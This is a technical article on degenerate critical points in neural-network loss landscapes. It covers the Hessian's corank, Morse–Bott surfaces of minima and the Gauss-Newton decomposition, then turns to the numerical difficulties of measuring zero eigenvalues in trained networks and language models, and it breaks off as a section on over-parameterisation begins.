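# Degenerate critical points in neural-network loss landscapes: the corank of the Hessian and its causes

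## What it means for a critical point to be degenerate

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of examples, small. The loss landscape is the graph of the loss over all parameter values. At a critical point, the slope of the landscape is zero in every direction, so a training method that follows the slope stops there. A critical point is degenerate if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has at least one zero eigenvalue there, which means the landscape has no curvature along the corresponding eigenvector. The corank of the Hessian is the number of its zero eigenvalues.

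Most smooth functions have no degenerate critical points, but the loss functions of neural networks have many, often with a large corank. The usual explanation is over-parameterisation, which in its simplest sense means that a network has more parameters than data points to fit. Redundant neurons, symmetries among the parameters, depth and the data themselves can also give the Hessian zero eigenvalues.

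### From the network to the Hessian

A feedforward network passes an input x, a vector with d coordinates, through a sequence of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to every coordinate of the result:

h = σ(Wx + b)

Each coordinate of h is the output of one neuron. The last layer multiplies and adds in the same way but omits σ, producing the network's k outputs. *Embedding Principle* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) and *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) both study networks of this form. The parameters are the entries of all the weight matrices and bias vectors, which together form one vector θ of length p. With a single hidden layer of m neurons, p = (d + 1)m + (m + 1)k. With 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, a small classifier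 of 784-pixel images therefore has 79,510 parameters.

The training data are n pairs of an input xᵢ and a desired output yᵢ. Write f(x; θ) for the network's output. The squared loss is

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖²

where the factor ½ only tidies the derivatives. The gradient ∇L is the vector of the p partial derivatives of L, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps against it. A critical point is a θ at which ∇L = 0.

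The Hessian H is the p by p matrix whose entry in row s and column t is ∂²L/∂θₛ∂θₜ. Near a critical point θ*, Taylor's formula has no linear term, because the gradient is zero, and it reads

L(θ* + v) = L(θ*) + ½ vᵀHv + terms of third order and higher

Since H is symmetric, it has p real eigenvalues and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. A step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by about ½λt², so the loss rises if λ is positive and falls if λ is negative. If λ is zero, the quadratic term vanishes and any change in the loss comes from higher-order terms.

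Cooper defines a degenerate critical point as one where the gradient vanishes and the determinant of H is zero. The determinant is zero whether H has one zero eigenvalue or a thousand, whereas the corank counts them. The corank equals p minus the rank of H, and it is the dimension of the kernel of H, the set of vectors v with Hv = 0. At a critical point, a smooth invertible change of coordinates with derivative matrix A replaces H by AᵀHA, which has the same numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues as H. The corank therefore stays the same, but the non-zero eigenvalues can change, as they do when one weight is measured in different units. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) makes the same distinction: the kernel is intrinsic, while the rest of the spectrum depends on how one measures lengths in parameter space.

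Critical points can also be classified by the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If all of them are positive, the point is a local minimum. If at least one is negative, the point is a strict saddle, a term that by convention also covers local maxima with a negative eigenvalue. Strict saddles are comparatively harmless because the loss falls at second order in some direction, and Cooper cites a result of Jordan and colleagues that gradient-based methods can escape them efficiently. A non-strict saddle is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum, yet its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. The function x² + y³ has one at the origin, where the eigenvalues are 2 and 0 and the function falls only at third order as y goes negative. Every non-strict saddle is degenerate, because if it had no zero eigenvalue, all its eigenvalues would be positive and it would be a local minimum.

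Such saddles occur in neural networks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) shows that in a deep linear network, whose activation function is σ(z) = z, the Hessian at the origin is entirely zero if there is more than one hidden layer. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists saddles without a negative eigenvalue among the features of deep landscapes that can make it harder for gradient descent to escape.

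One very small network will serve as a test case throughout this section. It has one input, one hidden neuron, one output, no biases and σ(z) = z. Its output is awx, where w is the neuron's input weight and a its output weight. On a single training sample with x = 1 and label y, its loss is

L(a, w) = ½(aw − y)²

### Why degeneracy needs an explanation

The Morse lemma describes everything that can happen near a non-degenerate critical point θ*. There are smooth local coordinates u₁, …, uₚ, all zero at θ*, in which

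L = L(θ*) − u₁² − … − uⱼ² + uⱼ₊₁² + … + uₚ²

where j is the number of negative eigenvalues of H. This is an exact identity near the point, with no error term. In one variable, for example, x² + x³ equals x²(1 + x), and the coordinate u = x√(1 + x) turns it into u². So non-degenerate critical points come in only p + 1 kinds, one for each value of j. They are also isolated, since the sum of squares above has no critical point except u = 0. Read backwards, this is a useful test: any critical point with other critical points arbitrarily close to it is degenerate.

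Almost every smooth function has only non-degenerate critical points. This can be shown with Sard's theorem, which states that the values a smooth map takes at points where its derivative is singular form a set of zero volume. Subtracting a small linear term cᵀθ from any smooth function L(θ) leaves its Hessian H unchanged and moves the critical points to where ∇L = c. The new function has a degenerate critical point only if c is a value that ∇L takes where its derivative, H, is singular. By Sard's theorem, almost no c is such a value. For example, x³ has a degenerate critical point at 0, but x³ − cx has two non-degenerate critical points, at ±√(c/3), when c > 0 and none when c < 0.

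A high corank is unlikely to arise by accident because it requires the Hessian to satisfy many extra equations. A critical point solves p equations in p unknowns, so one expects isolated solutions. Requiring a zero eigenvalue adds another equation, so there are more equations than unknowns. Corank c imposes c(c + 1)/2 independent conditions on a symmetric matrix, or 500,500 for a corank of 1,000.

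This reasoning does not apply to a network's loss, which is not a typical smooth function of p variables because it depends on θ only through the outputs f(xᵢ; θ). Changing the labels in the squared loss adds a linear combination of those outputs and a constant, which is generally not an arbitrary linear function of θ. A degeneracy that arises because the outputs are insensitive to some change of θ can therefore persist for every choice of labels.

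Degeneracy matters in practice because much of optimisation theory began from the non-degenerate case. Newton's method, for example, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of H, which does not exist at a degenerate point. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) noted in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* that proofs that gradient methods converge to minimisers had relied on a non-degenerate Hessian, which they called "a significant and untested assumption", though later work had relaxed it to allow non-isolated critical points.

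### Surfaces of critical points

The simplest way for a critical point to be degenerate is to belong to a continuous family of critical points. Suppose that some critical points of L form a smooth surface S of dimension s (a curve if s = 1). Let v be any direction tangent to S at θ*. Then there is a smooth curve θ(t) inside S with θ(0) = θ* and θ′(0) = v. The gradient is zero all along it:

∇L(θ(t)) = 0 for every t

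By the chain rule, differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 0 gives Hv = 0. Every tangent direction of S therefore lies in the kernel of H, so the corank is at least s.

With label y = 1, the small network fits exactly when its weights lie on the hyperbola aw = 1. At these points, the Hessian has diagonal entries w² and a² and off-diagonal entries 1. Its determinant is a²w² − 1 = 0, and its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + w². The vector (a, −w), which is tangent to the hyperbola, spans the kernel.

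Here the corank equals the dimension of the surface. A function is called Morse–Bott at a critical point if the nearby critical points form a smooth surface with this property. Equivalently, H is nondegenerate when restricted to the directions perpendicular to the surface. *Sharper Convergence Rates for Nonconvex Optimisation via Reduction Mappings* (2025) presents the property as a relaxation of the classical theory, suited to problems in which symmetries produce whole families of minimisers.

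Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, work out a slightly larger example. It has one neuron with an exponential activation and d inputs, so the output is a·exp(w·x) with d + 1 parameters, and there is one training sample. The exponential is never zero, so the derivative with respect to a vanishes only when the network fits the sample exactly, with a = y·exp(−w·x). These points form a surface of dimension d. The Hessian on it has rank 1 and hence corank d, so the loss is Morse–Bott. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves the same property along a manifold of optimal parameters in a model built on softmax attention, the mechanism by which transformers weigh the parts of their input. The tangent space of that manifold equals the kernel of the Hessian at each point.

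### Four functions of two variables

"Degenerate", "not isolated" and "flat" are easy to run together, and four small functions keep them apart.

| Function | Eigenvalues of H at the origin | Corank at the origin | Critical points near the origin | Morse–Bott at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2, 2 | 0 | the origin only | yes |
| x² | 2, 0 | 1 | the line x = 0 | yes |
| x² + y⁴ | 2, 0 | 1 | the origin only | no |
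| x²y² | 0, 0 | 2 | both axes | no |

The functions x² and x² + y⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. However, x² has a whole line of minima through the origin, while x² + y⁴ has a single minimum there. A zero eigenvalue therefore does not prove that other critical points lie arbitrarily close, although a critical point that has others arbitrarily close must have a zero eigenvalue.

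They also behave differently under training. If we follow the negative gradient continuously from a starting value of 1, x shrinks like exp(−2t) under x², while y equals 1/√(1 + 8t) under y⁴, which is still about 0.035 at t = 100. According to *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (2023), the Morse–Bott property at the minima of a twice continuously differentiable function is essentially equivalent to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss. Under that condition, gradient descent converges exponentially. The function x² satisfies it despite its singular Hessian, and x² + y⁴ does not. Degeneracy therefore doesn't prevent fast convergence if every direction of zero curvature is tangent to a smooth surface of minima.

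The function x²y² is, up to a factor of ½, the loss of the small network with label y = 0, whose output awx is correct whenever a or w is zero. At the point (x, 0) with x ≠ 0, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2x², so the corank is 1 and matches the dimension of the axis. At the origin, where the axes cross, the set of minima is not smooth and the corank is 2, although each axis still has dimension 1. The function is x⁴ along the diagonal x = y, so the diagonal direction lies in the kernel at the origin even though the loss rises along it.

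### Constant loss does not imply a zero eigenvalue

A flat direction is tangent to a curve along which the loss stays constant. A kernel direction need not be flat, as the y-axis for x² + y⁴ and the diagonal for x²y² show. A flat direction can also lie outside the kernel, and overlooking this is a common source of error in arguments about saddles.

Suppose L is constant along a curve θ(t) that passes through a critical point with velocity v. Differentiating L(θ(t)) twice gives vᵀHv plus a term proportional to the gradient, which is zero at the critical point. So vᵀHv = 0, which is weaker than Hv = 0. If v has coefficients cᵢ in an orthonormal eigenbasis of H, then vᵀHv = Σ λᵢcᵢ². When no eigenvalue is negative, as at a local minimum, every term in the sum must be zero, so v lies in the kernel. When H has eigenvalues of both signs, positive and negative terms can cancel, so v need not lie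 in the kernel. Arjevani gives the example x² − y², which is constant along the lines x = y and x = −y through the origin, although its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2 and its kernel contains only the zero vector.

The same thing happens in the small network with label y = 1. The origin is a critical point, and the output is zero and the loss is ½ everywhere on the a-axis (w = 0) and the w-axis (a = 0). Yet the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so its corank is 0. The tangent-direction argument does not apply because the other points on the axes are not critical. For example, the gradient at (a, 0) is (0, −a), which is nonzero when a ≠ 0.

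A saddle can lie on a high-dimensional set where the loss is constant and still be nondegenerate. For example, the sum of q terms of the form xᵢ² − yᵢ² has 2q variables and is constant on the q-dimensional space where every xᵢ equals yᵢ, but its Hessian at the origin has corank zero. Proving that a saddle is degenerate requires a curve of critical points through it, or a direct calculation showing that Hv = 0 for some nonzero vector v, where H is the Hessian at the saddle.

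The literature does not use "degenerate" uniformly. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, describes the Hessian at every critical point of a deep linear network as "degenerate" in the sense that vᵀHv vanishes for some non-zero v. The Hessian at the origin of the small network with y = 1 meets that description but has no zero eigenvalues.

### Two parts of the Hessian

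For a network, H splits into two matrices that behave quite differently. Take the squared loss with one output (k = 1), and write rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ for the error on sample i. Differentiating L once with respect to θₛ gives

∂L/∂θₛ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₛ

Now differentiate with respect to θₜ. The product rule produces one term from the derivative of rᵢ, which is ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₜ, and another from the derivative of the second factor:

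∂²L/∂θₛ∂θₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ (∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₛ)(∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₜ) + (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ ∂²f(xᵢ)/∂θₛ∂θₜ

The first sum is the Gauss-Newton term G = JᵀJ/n, where J is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, with one row for each sample and one column for each parameter. G has no negative eigenvalues, since vᵀGv = ‖Jv‖²/n ≥ 0. The second sum, the residual term, weights the curvature of each output by the error on that sample, and its eigenvalues can have either sign. With k outputs, both sums also run over the outputs and J has kn rows.

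If the network fits every sample exactly, all the errors rᵢ are zero, so the residual term vanishes and H = JᵀJ/n. Then Hv = 0 exactly when Jv = 0. The kernel of H therefore consists of the parameter changes that leave every training output unchanged to first order, and the corank depends only on the network's first derivatives.

This makes some Hessians easy to find by hand. Luo and colleagues study two-layer networks fitted to data from a smaller network of the same type. An example is a network of two exponential neurons with two inputs each and no biases (six parameters in all), fitted to data from a single neuron with input weights w̄ and output weight ā. The fit is exact whenever both neurons have input weights w̄ and their output weights add up to ā, and these solutions form a line in parameter space. With at least five samples in general position, almost every point on the line has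 no exact fits near it except those on the line. On the line, the derivative of the output with respect to each parameter is a multiple of one of three functions of the input: exp(w̄·x), x₁exp(w̄·x) and x₂exp(w̄·x). So H has rank 3 and corank 3, while the set of minima has dimension 1. One kernel direction runs along the line. The other two pull the neurons' input weights apart so that their effects on the output cancel to first order, and the loss rises along them at fourth order, as x² + y⁴ does along y. The loss is not Morse–Bott anywhere on the line.

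Away from exact fits, the residual term can remove degeneracy as well as add to it. At the origin of the small network, both first derivatives of the output are zero, so G is the zero matrix, with corank 2. The corank of H at this point depends on the label. If y = 1, the error is −1 and the residual term supplies the eigenvalues 1 and −1, so H has corank 0. If y = 0, the error is zero and H keeps the full corank of 2.

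For a general loss ℓ applied to the output, the same derivation puts the second derivative ℓ″ into the Gauss-Newton term and replaces the error in the residual term with the first derivative ℓ′. Sagun and colleagues argue that the residual term is negligible near a minimum if ℓ′ is uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the output. This lack of correlation is an assumption about the trained network, since a zero average gradient does not make the terms for individual samples zero. For two-class cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, ℓ′ has size 1 − q and ℓ″ is q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The size of ℓ′ never reaches zero at finite parameter values, and both derivatives shrink at the same rate as the fit improves, so a good fit alone does not make one term small relative to the other. Arjevani objects more broadly to explanations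 based on the Gauss-Newton term, because large kernels also appear where the residual term is far from negligible, including on large sets of points that are not critical.

The residual term is also zero for the expected squared loss, the average over the whole data distribution, if the network's output at each x equals the average label at that x. Even if the labels are so noisy that no network fits them all, the errors at each x then average to zero. Arjevani uses an identity of this kind, under a condition known as well specification, to calculate Hessians at optimal parameter settings.

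All of these formulas assume that the outputs have second derivatives. The ReLU activation, σ(z) = max(0, z), has a kink at zero, and Arjevani shows how this can cause a second derivative to be wrongly computed as zero. The example is the average of σ(X − w) as a function of w, where X is a standard normal random variable. For almost every individual value of X, the second derivative with respect to w is zero, so software that differentiates sample by sample and then averages returns zero. The true second derivative of the average is the normal density at w, which is about 0.4 at w = 0.

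## How the corank is measured, and what trained networks show

The corank is the number of eigenvalues that are exactly zero, but because of rounding, computed eigenvalues rarely are. To measure the corank, one finds a point where the network's gradient is very small, computes the eigenvalues of H there, and counts those whose absolute value is below some threshold. Each step can introduce errors, which limit what one can conclude from the published spectra of trained networks.

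### Getting close enough to a critical point

The Hessian H of the one-neuron loss ½(aw − 1)² has a zero eigenvalue everywhere on the curve aw = 1. If training stops slightly off the curve, at a = w = √(1 + δ), the gradient has length about 1.4δ and the eigenvalues of H are 2 + 3δ and −δ. So if training stops with a gradient of length 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, the zero eigenvalue appears as −10⁻⁴, or as +10⁻⁴ if the weights stop on the other side of the curve. A threshold of 10⁻⁶ would not count it as zero.

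How small the gradient must be for a point to count as critical depends on the network. Frye (2020), in *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions*, calibrated this cutoff on a linear autoencoder, a linear network that learns to reproduce its input through a narrower layer. Theory gives all of this network's critical points, so Frye could check the numerical ones against them. With 16 inputs and 4 hidden neurons, the loss and the share of negative eigenvalues matched theory for points where the squared length of the gradient was below 10⁻¹⁰, but a cutoff of 10⁻⁸ was too loose.

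### Calculating the eigenvalues

The basic tool is the Hessian-vector product, Hv. For a fixed vector v, ∇L·v is a function of the parameters whose gradient is Hv. Software can therefore calculate Hv in a few times the time it takes to compute one gradient, without forming H. Applying this to each of the p coordinate vectors gives H column by column. Sagun and colleagues obtained exact Hessians this way for networks of about 5,000 parameters. Memory limits this method, because H has p² entries. Storing H takes about 50 gigabytes for the small image classifier with 79,510 parameters. For a language model with 150 million parameters, it would take 90 petabytes even at 32 bits per entry.

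For large networks, researchers use the Lanczos method:

1. Start with a random unit vector q₁ and calculate Hq₁.
2. Subtract the component of Hq₁ along q₁ and rescale the remainder to length one. This gives q₂.
3. Multiply the newest vector by H, subtract its components along the earlier vectors, rescale, and repeat for m steps.
4. Collect the components and lengths from these steps in an m by m matrix, which has non-zero entries only on and next to its diagonal, and calculate its eigenvalues.

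Each of these m numbers, called Ritz values, represents a group of eigenvalues of H. Its weight is the squared first entry of the matching eigenvector of the small matrix. A random unit vector has on average 1/p of its squared length along each eigenvector of H, so p times the weight estimates the number of eigenvalues in the group. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature averages the weighted Ritz values over several random starting vectors to estimate the spectral density, the share of eigenvalues in each range of values. *WinQ* (2026), a paper on training language models with low-precision weights, applies this procedure to a loss averaged over 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

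Rounding also makes the vectors q₁, q₂, … gradually stop being perpendicular, and the method then returns spurious copies of eigenvalues it has already found. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy dropped quickly after about 100 steps unless they stored every vector and repeatedly restored perpendicularity. Storing the vectors for 1,200 steps on a model with 150 million parameters took 750 gigabytes.

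The products Hv can also be inexact. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, approximate them by the difference between the gradients at θ + εv and θ − εv, divided by 2ε. They estimate a typical error of 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. The computed spectrum also depends on the step ε. On a language model with 160 million parameters, the large isolated eigenvalues appeared for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻² they disappeared and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

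### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that a network with ten parameters has these (invented) eigenvalues:

12, 3, 0.4, 2 × 10⁻³, 5 × 10⁻⁵, −3 × 10⁻⁶, 8 × 10⁻⁸, 2 × 10⁻¹¹, −4 × 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁶

The numerical rank is the number of eigenvalues whose absolute value exceeds the threshold, and the measured corank is the number of the rest.

| Threshold | Numerical rank | Measured corank |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 8 | 2 |
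| 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 | 3 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 6 | 4 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 6 |
| 10⁻² | 3 | 7 |

Rounding sets a lower limit on sensible thresholds. In 64-bit arithmetic the relative error is about 10⁻¹⁶, so with a largest eigenvalue of 12 the last two entries are indistinguishable from zero. In 32-bit arithmetic it is about 10⁻⁷, so everything below roughly 10⁻⁶ is noise. By Weyl's inequality, if the calculated matrix differs from H by a symmetric error matrix E, no eigenvalue moves by more than the largest absolute eigenvalue of E. An eigenvalue of H is therefore certainly non-zero if its calculated absolute value exceeds that bound, and may be zero otherwise. Measurement can thus put an upper limit on the corank, but proving that the corank is non-zero takes an argument about the network's structure.

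The threshold also depends on units. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 multiplies every eigenvalue by 1,000, so it makes sense to set the threshold relative to the largest eigenvalue. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because changing the units of a single weight changes the ratios between eigenvalues.

An estimated spectral density determines the corank even less precisely. Its error is usually stated as a Wasserstein distance, the average distance the estimated eigenvalues would have to move to match the true ones. If a matrix has a million eigenvalues and exactly 900,000 are zero, changing those zeros to 10⁻⁸ reduces the corank from 900,000 to 0 but moves the spectrum by less than 10⁻⁸. An estimate with a larger error than that fits both spectra equally well.

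*Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru, 2021) proves that slightly more than 12/t Lanczos steps, with enough random starts, keep the error below t times the width of the spectrum with high probability. The survey *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) gives a similar bound of 38/ε steps for an expected error of ε when all eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. For ε = 10⁻⁸, this is 3.8 billion steps, far more than the million parameters in the example.

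These are worst-case guarantees, and resolution is better in practice. Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so 10,000 steps would reach about 10⁻⁸ of the largest. Eigenvalues below this lower limit still merge into one peak at zero.

### Gradient-flat points

Ordinary training leads towards low loss, so researchers who want to study saddles need methods that look for critical points of every kind. These methods can stop at points that are not critical. One of them minimises the squared length of the gradient, ‖∇L‖². The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so the method stops wherever H∇L = 0. This holds at critical points, but also wherever a non-zero gradient lies in the kernel of H. Frye calls the latter strict gradient-flat points. Newton-type methods can also stop there. They look for a step s with Hs = −∇L, but every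 vector of the form Hs is perpendicular to the kernel. At a strict gradient-flat point, therefore, no step reduces the mismatch between Hs and −∇L, and the best choice is s = 0.

Frye illustrates this with a function of two variables:

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40

Its only critical point is (−3, 0), where the Hessian has eigenvalues 21 and 10 and the corank is 0. At (√2, 0) the slope in the x direction is 9 − 4√2, or about 3.3, but the second derivative in that direction is 3x² − 6 = 0. A Newton method that Frye tested converged to this point from many starting positions. Anyone who mistook it for a critical point would report a corank of 1 for a function that has no degenerate critical points. This mistake always makes a function look more degenerate than it is, since a strict gradient-flat point has a singular Hessian by definition.

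To see how often this happens in neural networks, Frye ran the same method on three small ones with a smooth activation function:

- An autoencoder had hidden layers of 8 and 16 neurons and learned from 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. Of 100 runs, 14 ended with a squared gradient below 10⁻¹⁰ and so probably near a critical point. Another 28 ended in a gradient-flat region, where nearly all of the gradient lay in the approximate kernel, and the other 58 ended in neither. In 89 runs the method passed through at least one point where over 90% of the gradient was in the kernel, by Frye's measure.
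- A classifier had hidden layers of 12 and 8 neurons and used the same images. About 90% of 60 runs met a gradient-flat point, though fewer ended at one.
- A classifier with 1,160 parameters memorised shuffled labels for only 50 images. Of 50 runs, 33 ended with a squared gradient above 10⁻⁸, and 31 met gradient-flat points.

The method found true critical points in 80% of its runs on the linear autoencoder, so a faulty program is an unlikely explanation. However, Frye's test does not distinguish an exact kernel from directions with very small eigenvalues. The results therefore show that near-zero curvature is common along the search paths, but not whether it is exactly zero. Frye argues that two well-known studies of critical points, by Dauphin and colleagues (2014) and by Pennington and Bahri (2017), probably counted many gradient-flat points as critical points. Pennington and Bahri accepted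 points with a squared gradient of up to 10⁻⁶.

### Unfinished training

Gradient descent follows the gradient whatever H is, so it does not stop at strict gradient-flat points, but people end the run before it reaches a critical point. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond* (2016), Sagun, Bottou and LeCun report a final gradient length of about 10⁻⁴ in their smallest experiments and acknowledge that training does not, strictly speaking, converge to a critical point. In a 2017 follow-up, Sagun and colleagues kept training long after the loss had levelled off and still found negative eigenvalues, orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones. Some of these may be zeros that the leftover gradient has displaced, as in the calculation with δ above. Others may be real directions of descent, and we can't tell which are which from their size alone.

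With cross-entropy loss, the measured corank can grow during training even if the network's structure doesn't change. If a network can classify every training example correctly and nothing penalises large weights, the loss has no minimum at finite weights. As the fit keeps improving, ℓ′ and ℓ″ both shrink towards zero, and all the eigenvalues can eventually fall below a fixed threshold and be counted as zero. Setting the threshold relative to the largest eigenvalue removes much of this effect.

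### Curvature that automatic differentiation misses

With ReLU networks, a computed second derivative can be wrong no matter how long one trains. In the example from Arjevani, the mean F(w) of σ(X − w) for a standard normal X has a second derivative of about 0.4 at w = 0, but automatic differentiation returns zero. The slope of σ(X − w) with respect to w is −1 when X is above w and 0 when it is below, so all the curvature of F comes from samples that cross the kink as w moves. Automatic differentiation misses these crossings because it differentiates one sample at a time, and using more samples does not correct the error.

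Comparing gradients at two nearby points detects the curvature. With 10,000 samples, about 80 lie between w = −0.01 and w = 0.01. Each changes the average slope by 1/10,000, for a total change of about 0.008. Dividing this by the distance of 0.02 gives a curvature of about 0.4, with a sampling error of about 0.045. Arjevani used finite differences as one check on calculations of this kind.

The zero second derivative is correct for a fixed training set, because the average over finitely many samples is piecewise linear, but it is a wrong estimate for the expected loss. Arjevani concludes that the Hessians in many empirical studies need not approach the Hessian of the expected loss as the number of samples grows. The missing curvature is part of the residual term, where it is multiplied by ℓ′, so it matters little where the network fits well and more at saddles and poor minima.

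### The first spectra

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 full-resolution MNIST images, using gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. They calculated the exact Hessian before and after training. After training, most eigenvalues formed a bulk around zero, with a few large positive ones well separated from it. Adding hidden neurons added eigenvalues to the bulk. They repeated the experiment with two clusters of points in the plane and networks of 18, 74, 162, 282 and 434 parameters. Each time, two eigenvalues stood apart from the bulk and grew when the clusters overlapped more. Training with the squared loss gave the same pattern, so the drift of the cross-entropy loss can't fully explain it. They present the results as histograms and don't report the share of eigenvalues near zero.

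Sagun, Bottou and LeCun interpret the bulk as a sign of over-parameterisation. But they also describe the Hessian as extremely singular for an MNIST network with only two hidden neurons. That network had 1,600 parameters and was trained on 1,000 images with 10 outputs each, so p < kn. At least some of this singularity comes from the data. If a pixel is black in every training image, its input weights never affect the output, and each of them contributes an exact zero eigenvalue.

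The 2017 paper includes numbers from which one can work out a share. Sagun and colleagues trained networks with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 neurons to tell apart clusters of random points, then counted the eigenvalues above 0.003. These are the results for ReLU networks with gradient descent:

| Clusters | Parameters | Eigenvalues above 0.003 | Share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,022 | 2 | 99.95% |
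| 10 | 4,270 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 50 | 5,510 | 49 | 99.1% |

The number of large eigenvalues closely follows the number of clusters. The last column doesn't give the corank, though, because the cutoff of 0.003 is far too large to identify zero eigenvalues. Sagun and colleagues chose it to isolate the large eigenvalues, by looking for a bend in the sorted list. Other rules gave different counts. With 20 clusters, cutting at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues left 4 above the cutoff, while cutting at the largest ratio left 21. With 5 clusters and a network that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, the same two rules gave 2 and 17.

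In a separate experiment, they trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden neurons on 1,000 MNIST images. The large eigenvalues barely changed as the networks grew, and the share of negative eigenvalues stayed about the same.

Arjevani has since repeated the experiments with clusters and reports that the bulk of eigenvalues near zero persists when there are far more samples than parameters. A histogram of eigenvalues can't give the exact corank, but theory can. In one of the smallest cases, with 18 parameters and two clusters, an exact calculation for the expected loss gives a corank of 12 at a family of global minima.

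### A test against exact predictions

In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) derived formulas for the rank of H in deep linear networks, so they could compare measured ranks with predicted ones. They formed the full Hessian in 64-bit arithmetic and decomposed it, because iterative estimates of the rank work only when a clear gap separates the large eigenvalues from the small ones. This forced them to shrink their images to 64 inputs.

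In tests of linear networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the measured rank of the Hessian equalled the predicted rank for every width, depth and sample size tested. The number of samples affected the rank only by changing how many independent directions the inputs span.

The rank was harder to determine for nonlinear networks. In a tanh network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons, many eigenvalues were tiny but not zero. With a threshold at machine precision, these eigenvalues counted toward the rank and put it well above the value from the linear formula, while a looser threshold brought it close to that value. For a ReLU network of the same size, Singh and colleagues rebuilt H from only as many eigenvectors as the linear formula predicts, with a relative error of 0.002%.

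That figure shows that the discarded eigenvalues are negligible for approximating H, but it is little evidence that they are zero. In the invented list of ten eigenvalues above, keeping only the largest four reproduces the matrix with a root-sum-of-squares error of about 0.0004%, yet at least four of the six discarded eigenvalues are non-zero. So the linear formulas give the exact corank for linear networks and, for other networks, a good estimate of how many eigenvalues are large enough to matter.

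Many of these measurements were taken at random initial weights, which are not critical points. When Singh and colleagues followed a ReLU network through training, the rank of H fell towards the rank of the Gauss-Newton term, as expected, since the residual term shrinks with the errors.

### Language models

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups used the Lanczos method on image classifiers and again found a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and roughly as many large ones as there were classes. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) used the same method to estimate the spectral density of a DeepSeek language model with 70 billion parameters, and Granziol and Juarev did the same for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion.

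The second estimate used only 10 Lanczos steps, so by the 1/m² rule it can't distinguish zero from an eigenvalue 1% the size of the largest. It also shows very large negative eigenvalues, so the model was far from a minimum of the loss on the Wikipedia articles used for the estimate. Granziol and Juarev did not know how OpenAI had trained the model, and they call the plot only indicative. Spectra like these establish that most directions have little curvature compared with the most curved ones, which is a much weaker claim than that the corank is large.

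Meterez and colleagues resolved much smaller eigenvalues in the bulk, down to roughly a millionth of the largest eigenvalue, using 1,200 Lanczos steps. They trained a language model with 150 million parameters, not counting those that convert between tokens and vectors, on 3 billion tokens. Calculating H with 100 million tokens instead of 10 million did not significantly change the spectrum.

Below the large eigenvalues, the measured spectrum has a long, smooth decline with no visible gap. In this tail the i-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton term and 0.65 for H itself. There is therefore no natural threshold below which to count eigenvalues as zero. As long as the pattern holds, lowering the threshold tenfold raises the numerical rank about 11-fold for the Gauss-Newton term and about 35-fold for H. The method cannot resolve whether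 the pattern continues down to the smallest eigenvalues or ends in a large group of exact zeros.

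## What over-parameterisation means, and what counting parameters proves

Measured spectra cannot prove that a critical point is degenerate, so a proof has to come from the structure of the network and its training data. The most common approach is to count parameters. If a network has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, some changes to the parameters should leave the fit unchanged. How much this argument proves depends on what "more than it needs" means, and researchers use "over-parameterised" in at least four senses.

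### Four meanings of the word

A network with one input, 10 hidden tanh neurons and one output has 10 input weights, 10 hidden biases, 10 output weights and one output bias, for a total of p = 31 parameters.

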